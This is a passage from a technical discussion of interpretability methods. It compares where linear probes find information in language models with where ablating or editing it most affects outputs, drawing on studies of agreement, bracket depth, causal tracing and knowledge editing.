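One experiment trained the mask on the last noun of phrases such as "the farmer near the parents". In GPT-2 small, switching off the selected neurons did the most damage in the first MLP, where the model's choice of verb fell nearly to chance. Since the verb has to agree with "farmer" but the mask was trained on "parents", these neurons seem to extract number from nouns in general. Linear probes could read the number from early on and stayed at ceiling through the rest of the network, so their accuracy gives no reason to single out the first MLP over any later block.

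In their main experiment, the team trained masks at the last token before the verb to find neurons that compute the subject's number there. Ablating the attention block in layer 6 caused the largest drop. The same block mattered most for choosing between "themselves" and "herself" or "himself". Linear probes again reached their ceiling early, which suggests that some information about the subject was available at this token before layer 6. The ablation therefore seems to have found the block that the choice of verb depends on most, rather than the first place where the information appears.

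In GPT-2 Medium, no block stood out for subject–verb agreement. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks redundantly compute the subject's number. If so, ablating one block at a time cannot locate that computation.

These ablations remove neurons that write to the stream, as in the last column of the table above, rather than the direction that a probe reads. They are also a form of zero ablation, and early layers may be sensitive to almost any damage. When the team looked for the neurons that extract number in GPT-2 Medium, the selected neurons mattered most in the first two MLPs, but removing random neurons did more harm in the first MLP than in the second. Each layer therefore needs its own random control.

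### Bracket depth in three fine-tuned models

Jiang compared the two curves in one Mamba model and two Pythia models, all fine-tuned to report the current nesting depth in a string of brackets. After every layer, Jiang fitted a probe for depth and deleted the probe's direction from the same activations. Such a deletion usually leaves the property readable, so the ablation curve measures how much losing one direction harms the output, not whether the model needs the information.

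The table shows means and standard deviations over four fine-tuning runs. Layers are numbered from 0, and each drop is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Drop there | Most damaging layer | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 (98.8%) | 18.6 ± 3.9% | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 (98.8%) | 3.8 ± 4.5% | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0% |
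| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 (99.0%) | 0.7 ± 0.6% | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9% |

In all three models, ablation did the most damage several layers before the probe's accuracy peaked. The contrast was sharpest in Mamba, where the damage almost disappeared between layers 19 and 23 while the probe's accuracy rose to its maximum. Deleting random directions did far less damage at each of the three most damaging layers, so the effect there is specific to the probe's direction.

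The exact location of the peaks is less certain. In Pythia-160M, the drops at layers 7 and 11 differ by about 12 points, with a standard error of about 10 if we treat the two layers as independent. In Pythia-410M, the difference is 17 points with a standard error of about 12. Picking the largest of 12 or 24 noisy averages also favours layers that happened to score high. Mamba is the only model where four runs clearly show that the ablation matters more at the earlier layer, with a difference of 46 points and a standard error of 10.

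The probe's peak layer is also uncertain because layers tie. Pythia-160M's probe is at or near its ceiling from layer 6 onward, so its peak at layer 11 means little. Jiang recommends naming the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. By that rule, depth first becomes fully readable between layers 6 and 10 in Pythia-160M, depending on the run. That range includes layer 7, where ablation does the most damage. In Mamba the range is 20 to 23, still after layer 19.

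Tied probe scores can also make training runs appear to differ. In a small four-layer Mamba, the probe scored 100% after more than one layer. The layer selected as best was layer 2 in two runs and layer 3 in the other two. Deleting the direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at layer 2 but had no effect at layer 3. Averaging over each run's "best" layer would therefore suggest that the runs differ in how much they rely on the direction, when only the selected layer differs.

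Jiang's conclusion that the two layers differ in every pretrained model tested also holds only for bracket depth. When Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M on Parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd) and on $S_3$ (the order of three shuffled objects), the probe and ablation curves both peaked at layer 11, where ablation caused drops of only 3.6 ± 6.4% and 1.7 ± 0.6%. In Mamba, no layer on either task had a drop three times as large as the drop from ablating random directions.

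### Why the probe peaked so late

Fine-tuning probably explains part of the gap. These models have to output the depth, and their output is a weighted sum of the last layer's normalized activation. Successful training therefore makes depth linearly readable at the end of the network, wherever the model computes it.

Jiang also probed larger models without fine-tuning them on the task. The probe for depth was most accurate at layer 3 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B (73%) and at layer 24 of 49 in Mamba-1.4B (76%), compared with 9% by chance. The comparison is loose because these models are larger and Jiang used only two random seeds, but neither probe peaked at the last layer.

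In a more controlled experiment, Jiang trained small transformers on the same bracket strings and varied only the training target. Some learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and others the depth. Jiang then probed both groups for the bracket type. After the third of four layers, the probe scored 96% in the first group and 54% in the second, where chance is 50%. How a probe's accuracy changes across layers thus depends on what the network was trained to predict, not only on its architecture.

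### Replacing the whole activation at layer 22

Deleting a single direction near the end of Mamba has little effect, but replacing the whole activation there changes the answer. Jiang took pairs of inputs whose correct answers differ at a position in the middle, and at that position copied the activation after layer 22 from the first input's run into the second's. This restored 98.4 ± 0.7% of the difference in the score for the first input's answer on brackets, and 97.5 ± 4.4% on Parity.

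By layer 22, the activation at that position almost fully determines the answer. The patch replaces all 768 numbers, so it also transfers whatever a single-direction deletion would leave behind. Its success doesn't show that layer 22 computes the depth. In the five-layer example, copying the whole stream after layer 4 would also transfer the answer, although layer 4 does not help compute it. Success at layer 22 is also partly guaranteed, because only one more layer follows. After layer 23, only the output step remains, so the patch must work perfectly.

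### Probing one activation and ablating another

The code can also cause a mismatch between the two curves. Jiang warns that a probe and an ablation must act on the same activation vector, which common software does not guarantee. A Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the stream it returns does not yet include that output. A researcher who stores that stream as the activation after the block is probing one layer too early. The resulting error was 31% of the size of the true activation in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end.

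The software for Pythia has a different problem. The last entry in its list of activations is the residual stream after the final normalization, but ablating the last block changes the stream before that normalization. The error is largest at the ends of the network, where researchers often report that a property is most readable.

In an earlier analysis, Jiang mistakenly applied the probe and the ablation to different activations, and fine-tuned Mamba seemed to have no fragile layer. The 46% drop at layer 19 appeared when both acted on the same activation.

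### Where a model recalls a fact and where to edit it

Causal tracing and editing success disagree in a similar way. Causal tracing corrupts a subject's name and then restores activations. Researchers who used it often assumed that the layers with the largest effects would be the best ones to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

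They used 652 facts that the model knew. For each fact, they traced the effect of restoring groups of five neighbouring MLP layers. They also edited the fact at nine different layers with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix of an MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p^*$ the probability afterwards, the success of the edit is

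$$\frac{p^*-p}{1-p}.$$

If tracing located the stored fact, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative ($-0.13$) at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

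Edit success was high at most layers, which left little variation to explain. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But the high scores are also evidence against the assumption, because edits at layer 6 worked even for the many facts whose largest tracing effects were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues report that the result held for other editing methods, models, datasets, measures of success and ways of locating facts.

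The five-layer example shows that an edit can succeed at a layer that stores nothing. Layer 5 takes no part in the original computation, but if someone changes its weights so that it adds $-2q$ to the coordinate that holds $q$, the network gives the opposite answer every time.

Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the editing task. Tracing results best predicted editing success in the variant most like tracing, where they corrupted the subject's name and trained the edit to restore the right answer. Even then, the tracing results explained only a small part of the variation in editing success, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

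*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison on LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in masked tokens instead of always adding the next one. Tracing, MLP ablation and a gradient method gave matching results for where the models recall facts. Across layers, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of edits was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had declined.

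The 0.98 is consistent with the result for GPT-J because it comes from comparing the profiles of whole layers, while Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts how well editing that fact will work. A model can have a range of layers where both effects tend to be large even if tracing does not help choose a layer for a particular fact.

### Flat probe curves and peaks without an effect

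Two further studies from 2026 report that how readable information is at a layer does not match how much it affects the model's output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both text and images. In Chameleon-7B, they took the difference between the average vectors for text tokens and image tokens and deleted that direction while the model worked on text alone. Deleting it at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following directions and raised it by 5.6 points on a logic task. In a separate run, deleting it at layer 20 had no clear effect on the task about following directions.

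A probe on the full activation distinguished the two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this reveals little about spatial reasoning, because the probe could tell the tasks apart by their wording, such as "left" in one and "True" in the other. A probe restricted to the deleted direction was also perfect at layer 5, but it did well throughout the first half of the network, so its accuracy does not point to layer 5 in particular.

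The size of the ablation effect is also hard to interpret. Accuracy on the directions task fell from 42% to about 14%, but the questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The ablated model must often have given an invalid answer or consistently chosen the wrong one, and a simple loss of spatial information would not cause that.

BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating images, showed the opposite pattern. For the direction taken from the understanding route, the restricted probe was most accurate in the last three layers, at 70% to 74%, but deleting that direction in layers 21 to 27 did not harm spatial tasks more than logic tasks. The probe's peak was modest, since it clearly beat probes on random directions only at layer 27.

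Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, trained probes on the Italian language model Minerva-7B to recognise prompts with a false premise, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". Accuracy peaked at 77% at layer 10 of 32 and fell to about 61% in layers 19 to 29. They then took 25 prompts on which the model had accepted the falsehood even though the true name was detectable inside the model. Deleting the probe's direction changed three outputs and corrected none, while deleting the direction associated with the false name corrected 11.

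Davide and Collovà conclude that the probe's representation has no causal role in the answer. But the probe worked best at layer 10, and they deleted its direction only in layers 19 to 29, so the layers in between could already have used the information. The outcome they looked for is also odd, because removing a signal that a premise is false should, if anything, make the model more likely to accept the premise. A better test would delete the direction around layer 10 on prompts where the model normally corrects the falsehood, and count how often it stops doing so.
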